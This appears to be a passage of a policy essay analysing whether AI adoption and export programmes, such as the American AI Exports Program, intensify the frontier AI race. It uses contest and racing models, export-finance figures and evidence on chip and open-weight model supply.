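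OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that pausing training and evaluation of the company's most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure, and it was arguing for standards that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without such limits. Both companies at least want others to believe that they lose customers when they delay.

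Customers may not notice many changes in which model leads, since a model can top an index by a small margin. Developers kept increasing their spending throughout the period, so short leads didn't make them give up. But they also have reasons to spend that don't depend on this year's customers, such as the hope of automating their own research.

### Which work keeps a premium

PitchBook argues that the price per token reveals almost nothing about what a task costs, because an agent may need many steps and several attempts. A simple calculation shows when the dearer model is the better buy. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $6 per million tokens of output for GPT-5.6 Luna and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a task takes a million tokens, Luna succeeds half the time and Sol 80 per cent of the time, and each failure costs *C* in staff time to find and repair. The expected costs are

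Luna: 6 + 0.5*C*  Sol: 30 + 0.2*C*

Sol is cheaper only when a failure costs more than $80. The success rates are invented, but they illustrate how long a premium can last. If next year's Luna succeeds 75 per cent of the time and Sol hasn't improved, the threshold rises to $480.

Long coding tasks often meet this condition, because an agent's mistake can take an engineer hours to find. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding coding test, compared with 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That gap of about ten points can justify a much higher price for a company that would otherwise pay engineers to fix what the weaker model gets wrong. Activant puts drug discovery in the same category, because the model costs very little compared with pursuing the wrong molecule.

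Customers on Vercel's service pay far more per token for back-office and recruiting work than for personal assistants. Vercel thinks this reflects how expensive a wrong answer is. That is plausible, but developers also charge less for text their models have recently processed, so the price per token is lower for applications that repeat more text.

The premium disappears soonest where an older model already does the job nearly perfectly. In summarising emails or sorting routine letters, for example, a better model can remove few mistakes, and the remaining ones do little harm. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that a great many people use models for creative role-play, where a model that scores higher on a mathematics test may be no more useful to them.

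However, customers don't always pay a premium when the stakes are high. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions, makes billions of calls a week to models trained further for its own purposes. Activant reports that this cut costs by 44 per cent and more than halved the delay. Notion, which makes writing and note-taking software, cut its delay from two seconds to 350 milliseconds in a similar way. A company that needs the same narrow kind of task done millions of times can afford to train a smaller model to do it well. A premium is more likely to last for work where mistakes would be serious and the tasks are too varied for such training.

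Even customers who buy only small models may give developers a reason to build large ones. Morningstar explains that a laboratory can train a large model and then use it to train cheaper, more efficient ones. If a tax office buys a small model made this way, the model may work so well partly because of a frontier training run that the office had no wish to fund. The frontier laboratory gains much less if the office uses an open-weight model that a competitor distilled from the laboratory's work.

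## When does a bigger market make rivals spend more on capability?

An adoption policy brings in some customers who will pay much more for a better AI model and others who barely notice the difference. It could therefore push developers to spend more on capability or to concentrate on cheap models for people who are content with what exists. Economists can work out which effect is larger using a simple mathematical model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to study lobbying.

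### A contest for customers

Tullock imagined bidders who spend money to win a political favour and don't get it back if they lose. In the AI version, *n* developers spend money on capability to win a market worth *V*. If developer *i* spends *x*<sub>i</sub>, it wins with probability

*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup> / Σ *x*<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>,

where the sum covers all the developers. The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending on capability decides the winner. If *r* is 0, everyone has the same chance whatever they spend. If *r* is 1, a developer that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three, and if *r* is 2, it wins four times in five. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, notes that the probability can also stand for a share of the prize, which suits AI better because several developers sell at once.

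A developer should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating the probability, and assuming that all the developers end up spending the same amount *x*, gives

*r*(*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*²*x*) = 1.

Each developer therefore spends *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. With two rivals, this is half of *r* times *V*.

The formula fails when *r* exceeds *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two rivals. Above that limit, each developer would expect to lose money by spending what the formula predicts, and would do better to spend nothing. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that two rivals would instead vary their spending unpredictably, and that their combined spending would, on average, equal the value of the prize.

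The table applies the formula to two rivals. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Market (*V*) | How far capability decides (*r*) | Each rival spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | $25 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 1 | $50 million | $100 million |
| $200 million | 0.5 | $25 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 0.25 | $12.5 million | $25 million |

When the market doubles, spending on capability falls only if the average *r* falls by more than half. A fall that large is unlikely when the growth comes from new customers, because existing customers still care about capability as much as before. Suppose coding customers spend $100 million and have an *r* of 1, and a government then persuades tax offices to spend another $100 million on sorting letters, where *r* is 0.25. If the same research helps to win both kinds of customer, the rivals spend half of (1 × 100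 + 0.25 × 100), or $62.5 million. The tax offices add $12.5 million of that, a quarter of what the same amount of new coding work would have added.

Spending falls to $25 million only if the coders stop caring too, perhaps because cheap models have become good enough for nearly everything they do. Customers' behaviour so far suggests that *r* is well above zero for long coding tasks and close to zero for routine letters, but it isn't enough to estimate its value precisely.

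*V* includes only the business still open to competition. If $120 million of a $200 million market comes from customers who won't switch suppliers, the rivals compete for the other $80 million and spend $40 million when *r* is 1. A ten-year hospital contract therefore gives developers much more reason to spend before the hospital signs it than afterwards.

Adoption may also attract new developers, which can raise total frontier spending while shrinking each company's training budget. With a $100 million market and an *r* of 1, five rivals spend $80 million in total, compared with $50 million for two. But each of the five spends $16 million, rather than $25 million, because each expects a smaller share of the market.

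Experiments support the formula fairly well where it applies. Baye and colleagues discuss one by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of people competed for $8. With *r* at 1, the formula predicts that they would spend $2 each, and they spent $2.24 on average. With *r* at 3, above the limit where the formula applies, it would have them spend $6 each, or $12 together, which is more than the prize is worth. They spent $3.34. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews later experiments, in which people often spent more than theory predicts. We don't know whether chief executives with billions of dollars behave like people competing for $8.

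### Taking risks to win

Rivals can also compete by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

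A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

*μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

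In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A commercial market may increase this danger, since developers can buy and test each other's products. However, they learn little this way about the models their rivals are training for next year.

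Market size has no role in this model, because a success is always worth 1. Making it worth 2 would change nothing, since teams would have twice as much to gain by winning and twice as much to lose in a disaster. That stops being true if a disaster also does harm, *D*, that doesn't grow with the market. Adding this harm to the model, with *V* as the value of success, changes the safety level to

*μ*/(*en*) × (1 + *D*/*V*).

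For two teams with *μ* and *e* at 1, a market worth 100 and harm of 50 produce a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If the market doubles and the harm stays at 50, the chance rises to 37.5 per cent. The bigger market makes the teams more reckless, even though neither spends more.

### What countries earn on the way to AGI

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams earn nothing until one of them finishes. Abraham and colleagues allow for earnings along the way in a second version of the two-country model, which earlier gave the expected benefit of accelerating as *q* × (*A* − *B*). Accelerating also exposes both countries to a shared cost *c*, such as the risk of losing control of AGI. If the two countries decide only once, each accelerates whenever *q*(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

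In the second version, AGI fails to arrive in any given year with probability *p*, and the countries collect that year's returns from existing AI instead. A country earns *C* if both hold back, and *F* if it accelerates while the other holds back. Mutual restraint can last if

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [*q*(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

An adoption policy can affect both *C* and *F*. With the earlier invented figures of 0.2 for *q*, 10 for *A* and 4 for *B*, the benefit of accelerating is 1.2. If *c* is 3, accelerating is not worthwhile, and two countries that decided only once could both hold back. If AGI instead has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, they can both hold back only if a country would earn less than 0.2 a year extra by accelerating alone. The market has this much influence because in nine years out of ten there are sales but AGI does not arrive.

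If customers will pay a little extra for the best AI, countries may break a truce that they would otherwise have kept out of fear of AGI. If customers are content with existing AI, accelerating adds costs but no sales, and adoption makes the truce easier to keep. In this model, the total value of AI sales matters less than the difference between what a cautious country and a hasty one can earn from them.

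The result depends on the assumption that countries guide what their companies do. Abraham and colleagues also admit that they combine the payoffs from developing AGI and from spreading it, which a country might pursue separately. An adoption strategist would say that this leaves out the choice between the two.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about two countries reaching a truce. In his RAND paper, the United States and China can sabotage each other, and both do, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the outcome worse, as does adding AGI-based "wonder weapons" or the chance to strike first. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control. If he is right, the promise of a large shared market won't be enough to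 secure a truce.

### When better models pay for more chips

In the models so far, developers spend because a rival might beat them, but frontier spending can also rise without rivalry. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that invests in chips and research, uses them to automate work, and reinvests some of the extra output in both. Automation makes further investment more attractive and helps pay for it, so growth can accelerate.

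In GATE, a single planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give people as much consumption as possible over time. The Epoch AI team chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Because the model has no competing companies, it can't be used to test whether adoption puts pressure on rivals. It does show that adoption could raise frontier spending even without rivalry, simply because useful machines are worth building.

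Investment in the model is slowed by the expense of expanding production quickly and by the caution of a planner who is unsure how much work AI can automate. In one version, investors revise their beliefs as they see results, so a successful programme to put AI into hospitals might raise frontier investment by far more than the hospitals pay. A well-publicised failure might reduce it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply a similar loop to individual companies as well as whole economies. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute and data needed to produce better models. Better models also help to invent more efficient ways of training the next ones, creating a second loop through research. The paper examines when such loops could make progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers.

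A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. If the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself, because each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of only the research loop, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They roughly estimate that the research loop would be strong enough on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by 15 per cent. They put the recent gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive and the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The engineers were very likely exaggerating, so the true figure is probably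 lower.

Roughly estimated from the same numbers, the research loop has a strength of nearly 0.6 at 9 per cent, so the market's economic loops would need to add a little over 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Revenue spent on training compute could supply all of that if each extra point on the index raised a developer's budget by 6 or 7 per cent. Over 16 points, the budget would nearly triple.

Anthropic's total compute spending grew almost fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That isn't enough to conclude that the loops have passed the threshold, because better models caused only part of the growth, and more compute also caused some of the improvement in the models. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They would like companies to disclose, among other things, how their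 financing costs respond to better models.

Fast growth doesn't prove that a feedback loop is at work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a separate model, finds that AI can improve rapidly without the improvement being self-reinforcing, and that self-reinforcing improvement can begin before progress visibly speeds up.

An adoption policy can raise spending without making the economic loop stronger. If government vouchers increase sales of every model by 20 per cent, developers have more money for chips. But a better model still raises revenue by the same percentage as before, so the elasticity hasn't changed. The loop becomes stronger if the policy makes revenue more sensitive to quality, for instance by requiring ministries to buy whichever model scores highest on a test. The same rule would raise *r* in Tullock's contest. A government that wanted wide use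 of AI without encouraging the frontier race could set a minimum standard and buy the cheapest model that meets it.

### Developers who want AGI anyway

Some developers would try to build AGI even if customers paid them nothing for it, for example because they hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this motive sharply from commerce. They say there is no such thing as a GDP race, because a race needs a clearly defined goal. They also doubt that a race to AGI has started.

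In Tullock's contest, a bigger market still raises spending when developers care mostly about reaching AGI first. If two rivals each value being first at $900 million, in addition to a $100 million market, and *r* is 1, they spend $500 million in total. If the market doubles, they spend $550 million. Two purely commercial rivals would also add $50 million, but here that raises total spending by only 10 per cent.

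The calculation assumes that both rivals can spend as much as they like. A developer that is desperate for AGI but can't raise enough money will put every spare dollar it earns into research. Its customers' money therefore affects the frontier more than it would at an ordinary company, which stops spending when it expects no further return. A developer like Google, with plenty of other income, may already be spending as much on AGI as it wants to.

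### When one government acts alone

Companies develop the models in these contests, but governments set the adoption policies. A government may favour its own country's developer, for example by promising to buy from it if it has the best model. That makes winning worth more to that developer than to its rival.

With *r* at 1 and a $100 million market, two rivals spend $25 million each. If an American government promise makes winning worth $200 million to the American developer, its spending rises to about $44 million. Its Chinese rival cuts spending slightly, to $22 million, because it is now less likely to win, but total frontier spending still rises.

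If China makes the same promise to its own developer, both developers spend $50 million, and each has the same chance of winning as it did before either government made a promise. The pressure on China comes through its government, which may not want its developer to fall behind even when the developer would rather cut its losses. A company also won't fully account for the dangers its haste creates for others, so a government can't count on its developers to hold back just because that would be better for the country.

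### When chips are scarce

Tullock's formula gives spending in dollars, and higher spending doesn't always buy more research. In Corchón's more general version, rivals buy less effort as its price rises, while their total spending stays the same.

Two developers competing for a $100 million market with *r* at 1 might spend a combined $50 million on 50 units of compute, at $1 million each. If the market doubles and no more compute is available, they bid the price up to $2 million per unit and pay $100 million for the same 50 units. The extra $50 million in frontier spending goes to their suppliers. Each developer feels more pressure to match the other, but they can't train larger models than before.

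Higher prices should eventually lead suppliers to build more computing capacity, but Cunningham and colleagues think that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit it. They also cite figures from The Economist on local opposition, which forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Where local opposition blocks new data centres, a policy that promotes AI adoption is more likely to raise the price of existing chips than to give researchers more of them.

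## What do government AI export programmes add?

The United States already favours its own AI companies in foreign markets through the American AI Exports Program. Under it, the Department of Commerce picks groups of American companies, recommends them to foreign buyers, and helps them get export licences and federal loans. The department doesn't buy any AI itself or promise anyone a sale.

Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days from 23 July to set up the programme. Commerce announced the launch on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

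### From the order to the first packages

Companies apply as a consortium led by an American "anchor" company. The first application period ran from April to June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each consortium to offer all five layers of an AI stack: hardware (which here includes cloud services), data, models, security and applications.

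Commerce presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from the United States, though a package that falls short can still qualify. Companies from "countries of concern", chiefly China, can't join a consortium. Other foreign companies can join, but they can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases and only in their home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the model for a package sold in France.

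A consortium doesn't need a buyer when it applies. If Commerce designates its package, American officials offer it to foreign governments and companies. They may also arrange meetings with foreign officials, prioritise the consortium's licence applications and refer it to federal agencies that can offer loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. But Commerce promises none of this help, and the order created no new fund to pay for it.

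The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). GPPi reports that this was more than officials said they expected, but far fewer than former Commerce officials had expected. In August, GPPi found the programme still in its "inception phase".

Commerce designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November, nearly two months later than it had intended for the last applicants. The consortia have only 19 lead companies, or anchors, because several companies lead more than one group. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake (The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's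 new name for AI in general. A second route, for groups formed around a single deal, was due to open on 30 November. These groups need only the layers that their customer wants (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

Commerce doesn't appear to have announced a sale or a federal loan for any designated package by early December. The closest to either is a plan for state-owned data centres in El Salvador, linked to Dell and Nvidia. Revista EyN's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador* reports that two federal agencies are discussing finance for it. One is the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which supports foreign purchases of American goods, and the other is the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests mainly in poorer countries. Neither has agreed to finance any of it, and the project has no published price.

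### Packages without a frontier model

A package must include a model, but the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* says that models "can be large foundation models or more specialized". A package for hospitals could use a small model that only reads X-rays.

Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to the model. A consortium can avoid this requirement by using an open-weight model, as long as an American company installs, supports and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular job). An American company could therefore adapt a free French model and sell it to a ministry in Kenya without paying a frontier developer.

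The programme doesn't require consortia to use a frontier model, but Commerce won't designate a package that uses an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. That excludes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which are among the strongest and cheapest open-weight models. A consortium that would have used one of them may choose a paid American model instead, so the programme probably sends more money to American frontier developers than it would if consortia could use any model.

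Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, offers its own xGen models along with models from other companies. Its announcement doesn't name those companies. If a foreign government buys this package, a frontier developer might receive much of the money or none of it.

### Who would receive the money?

The consortia haven't published prices, so the table below uses invented amounts to show how much depends on what the buyer chooses. Two proportions come from earlier estimates. Sequoia Capital counts chips as half the cost of a data centre, and Anthropic's spending on research compute rose by about 31 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

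| What the customer buys for $1 billion | Chip and server makers | Builders, power suppliers and local firms | Cloud, data, security and software companies | Frontier developer | Estimated research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre with an open-weight model | $500 million | $400 million | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Data centre with a frontier model | $500 million | $350 million | $50 million | $100 million | $31 million |
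| AI services from an American cloud company | $0 | $100 million | $500 million | $400 million | $124 million |

A frontier developer earns much more from a country that rents AI services than from one that wants its own data centre, because the latter mostly buys chips and buildings. A country that rents may not need government finance, since it has no building to pay for in advance.

The table leaves out money that reaches frontier research indirectly. Chip makers and cloud companies own shares in AI developers, and Google and Microsoft build their own models, so some of what these companies earn in El Salvador could pay for research elsewhere. Exporting chips has the opposite effect while they are scarce, because American laboratories cannot use the chips sent to El Salvador. A data centre running an open-weight model could therefore slightly reduce frontier research until chip supply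 meets demand.

EXIM approved $8.7 billion of transactions in the 2025 financial year, for every kind of export, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). In 2019, Congress told the bank to aim at least 20 per cent of its portfolio at AI and nine other strategic sectors. If it spent that entire fifth, $1.74 billion in a year, on AI services like those in the last row of the table, and none of the sales would have happened otherwise, spending on research compute would rise by about $216 million. Even this very generous estimate is less than 4 per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on research compute in half a year, which was at least $5.93 billion.

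The real figure is likely to be far smaller. Mining makes up 40 per cent of EXIM's exposure, and the bank will lose its authority to make new loans at the end of December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The DFC has more to invest, having approved over $8 billion in a single day in September. But the digital projects it approved that day were a Ukrainian mobile network and a company that builds digital infrastructure in Africa (The Tribune's *US International Development Finance Corporation announces more than $8 bn in investments*), neither of which sells frontier models.

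A $1 billion loan is worth less to the buyer than a $1 billion gift, because the buyer has to repay it. If EXIM charges 5 per cent interest where a bank would have charged 7, the buyer saves $20 million in the first year. A rich country would rarely choose an AI supplier for a saving of that size. But a country that no private bank will lend to may be unable to buy anything without the loan.

### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

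Many of the companies that Commerce now promotes were selling abroad long before the programme existed. Salesforce's technology, for example, already supports governments in more than 30 countries. If another government buys the Salesforce package, Commerce can count it as a success, but to credit the programme with the sale, we would need to know whether Salesforce would have won the contract without help.

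Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. GPPi also doubts that companies with working sales channels around the world need the programme. It suggests that they may use public help for sales they could have made alone, or that the government may claim their deals as political victories. If companies would have made four fifths of the sales anyway, the $31 million of research compute in the table's second row would fall to about $6 million, and the programme would have little effect on either adoption or the frontier race.

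The U.S. Department of Commerce gives some weight to this problem. It prefers applications for markets where American officials can influence a buyer who is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. However, its *FAQs* list only grounds for rejecting an application that relate to the programme's rules, its policy goals, national security and cybersecurity, not the likelihood that a company would succeed without help. Commerce also sets no limit on the number of packages, so designated groups will often compete with one another. If a group led by IBM takes a contract from one led by Microsoft, American exports don't grow.

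Some evidence suggests that export finance can create sales. EXIM couldn't approve large deals for most of 2015 to 2019, first because Congress let its authority lapse and then because its board had too few members. The National cites a Stanford study which found that global sales fell by 18 per cent in those years at American companies that relied on the bank. But Microsoft and Nvidia found foreign customers without relying on EXIM, so the same support would probably add a much smaller percentage to their sales.

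The programme is more likely to make a difference in a place like El Salvador, where construction can't start until somebody approves the finance. It could also matter where Huawei is the main competitor. If American officials persuade a government to spend $1 billion on an American stack instead of a Chinese one, American exports rise by $1 billion, but worldwide adoption stays about the same because the country would have used AI either way. The sale affects the frontier race only if the American suppliers spend more of the money on frontier models than the Chinese suppliers would have, or if losing or winning the sale leads either side to compete harder.

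So the programme would affect the race most if it won contested markets, as Winter-Levy and Tawil want, because that would give Chinese developers a new reason to hurry. Approving deals that would have happened anyway doesn't have this effect, though it wastes officials' time.

### OpenAI for Countries

Companies also make offers like these on their own. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, two months before Trump signed the order. It offered to help governments build data centres, to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to each country, and to raise money for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre building programme. The first partnership was Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi.

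OpenAI's deals with partner countries fund frontier development much more directly than most of the government's packages could. OpenAI earns money when people in the partner country pay to use its model, and the partner's investment can pay for compute that OpenAI uses for research. A buyer of a government-backed package might never deal with a frontier developer.

OpenAI's offer is also evidence that sales would have happened without the government's programme, since the company was already looking for countries to sell to. Shortly before the November announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the companies Commerce named (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*). If a country then signs up with OpenAI, it will be hard to tell whether the company's offer or the government's persuaded it.

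But OpenAI presented its offer as a joint effort with the American government, and it needed the government's permission to send advanced chips to Abu Dhabi.

### Licences may matter more than loans

On 23 November, a week after it named the consortia, Commerce agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Commerce valued the chips at tens of billions of dollars, several times what EXIM approves for all exports in a year. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 chips would go to Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Commerce negotiated the deal directly with Qatar's government and did not present it as part of the export programme.

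Permission to export the chips adds something only if the export controls would otherwise have stayed in place for security reasons, which seems likely, and if the chips would not have gone to another customer. The second condition is doubtful while chips are scarce. Although permission looks like the clearest thing a government can add, because the chips can't lawfully leave without a licence, the government would only be removing an obstacle that it created. The deal therefore adds nothing compared with a world without export controls.

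The export programme offers a smaller benefit by speeding up the decision on each licence. Suppose a sale earns the frontier developer $100 million a year, and a faster decision brings it forward by four months. The developer gains a one-off sum of about $33 million in revenue and, at 31 cents per dollar, spends about $10 million more on research.

Faster licence decisions became more valuable to at least some buyers in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian telephone company needs one and would benefit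 from having its application prioritised. Priority helps most with sales to countries that want to own their hardware, and frontier developers earn the least from those sales.

GPPi thinks the American government could go further and let countries have restricted technology only if they also buy the rest of the American stack. That could win sales that loans and introductions would not. It would also make access to the best American models and chips part of the deal, so the government would have a stronger reason to keep them ahead of China's.

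### An order with two aims

In the first section of the order, Trump sets two goals for the United States, to lead in frontier AI and to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. He gives technological dominance as one of the reasons. The programme was never based on the claim that a country can spread AI without speeding up the frontier race, and the administration would welcome export sales that helped to pay for the next frontier model.

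The order does much less for frontier AI development than this language suggests. It offers finance for export packages, not training runs. Its only passage about investing in AI development concerns small businesses, which don't train frontier models. Officials who wanted to speed up frontier research would have easier ways to do it than lending to countries such as El Salvador.

The administration is also divided about exports. GPPi describes large differences within and between the departments involved, and a continuing tension between promoting exports and controlling them. Revista EyN notes that Trump has recently talked of discouraging American companies from building data centres abroad, which is hard to reconcile with financing one in Central America.

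China's government may pay more attention to the administration's language than to the small sums involved. The programme now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, and its sponsors describe it as a way to beat Chinese rivals, although what it sells can be as modest as an open-weight model for a farm ministry. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States is using exports to win the frontier race, and could therefore raise their own spending. There is no public evidence that they have raised it because of this programme.

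## Does winning export markets require the most capable models?

If foreign customers always buy the most capable AI, a country has to lead the frontier race to lead in exports, so an adoption strategy that includes exports will push its developers to race. If customers care more about price or control over their data, a country could export a lot of AI with models several months behind the frontier.

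The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, comes near the first view in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It argues that China can gain influence by exporting AI only if its products are attractive, and that the United States can prevent this by selling better ones. Investors seem to be making a similar bet. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) describes cloud companies and AI developers spending hundreds of billions of dollars, hoping to profit from the best models.

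Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, takes the second view in Asia Times. He thinks most Asian economies want "affordable tools, reliable infrastructure, local-language capability and protection against lock-in". Frontier models and less capable ones might both offer all of these.

The America First Policy Institute itself gives an example of a worse product winning. Around 2000, the European mobile-phone standard, GSM, competed with an American one, CDMA. CDMA was technically better, but more companies adopted GSM, which had over 90 per cent of the market by 2014. I doubt this is a good precedent for AI models, because a phone has to work with the local network, whereas a hospital can use Claude while the hospital next door uses Qwen. Chips are a closer match, because many developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools.

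The answer also depends on what counts as winning. Yang notes that American labs dominate in revenue while Chinese models lead in downloads, so each country can claim to be ahead.

### Huawei's chip shortage

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In June 2026, it was considering offering its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). By September, it was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

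Later that month, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, ruled out a full international expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes him as saying that the company couldn't make enough chips even for China. He said Huawei would send limited numbers to some countries with particularly strong demand, but didn't name them.

Huawei's AI chips were indeed in short supply in China. The Ascend 910C had sold out there by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Huawei also raised the price of a newer chip, the 950DT, by 60 per cent. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

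Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, a 950DT performs one quadrillion operations a second in a number format often used for training, while Nvidia's B300 performs ten quadrillion. In theory, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would match 16,000 B300s. If the 300,000 chips that the United States agreed to let Qatar import were all B300s, Huawei would need to supply three million 950DTs to provide the same computing power.

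American policy is partly responsible for the shortage. In *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have limited China's chip production, and that Chinese customers use up the chips it does make. CNAS warns that selling China large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips would make it easier for China to export its own chips.

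Customers may not need the newest chip. The H200 dates from 2023, yet Liang reports that Chinese chips still can't fully replace it. A tax office that only wants to run a finished model could use H200s for years. Huawei can partly make up for slow chips by linking more of them together, but this takes a lot of electricity, so its systems are less attractive where customers can get chips from Nvidia or AMD.

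A country can export chips without having the best AI model. An Nvidia server in Qatar can run Alibaba's Qwen. If Chinese developers overtook Anthropic and OpenAI next year, Nvidia could still sell its chips abroad, and Huawei couldn't make enough to replace them.

### Chinese open-weight models abroad

China's models don't have this supply problem, because anyone can download another copy of an open-weight model. They still have to be good enough, and estimates of their lag vary. Epoch AI estimated four months and Graylin two or three. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones and the other two compare countries, but these gaps are similar because the strongest open-weight models are mostly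 Chinese.

The gap on particular tasks can be much larger than the average lag. In July, British and American government testers assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never exploited a flaw fully enough to run its own code, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

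The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from those models. Still, a bank that wants AI to find security flaws in its software before criminals do would lose far more by choosing Kimi than one would expect from a four-month lag.

For other tasks, a Chinese model may be better. CNAS reports that Chinese open-weight models outperform American alternatives in a wide variety of languages, including some with few speakers, though this doesn't necessarily mean they beat the best closed American models. The two views are therefore hard to separate, since a ministry in Nairobi that chooses a model for its Swahili is also choosing the most capable model for its purposes.

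Developers can also improve an open-weight model after its release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that other developers had trained further. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release of the same size on standard tests, and the gains were largest for small models. A buyer with a narrow task can therefore make up some of the lag without waiting for the next release.

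It is much harder to say how many people outside China use these models. The table lists the main measures.

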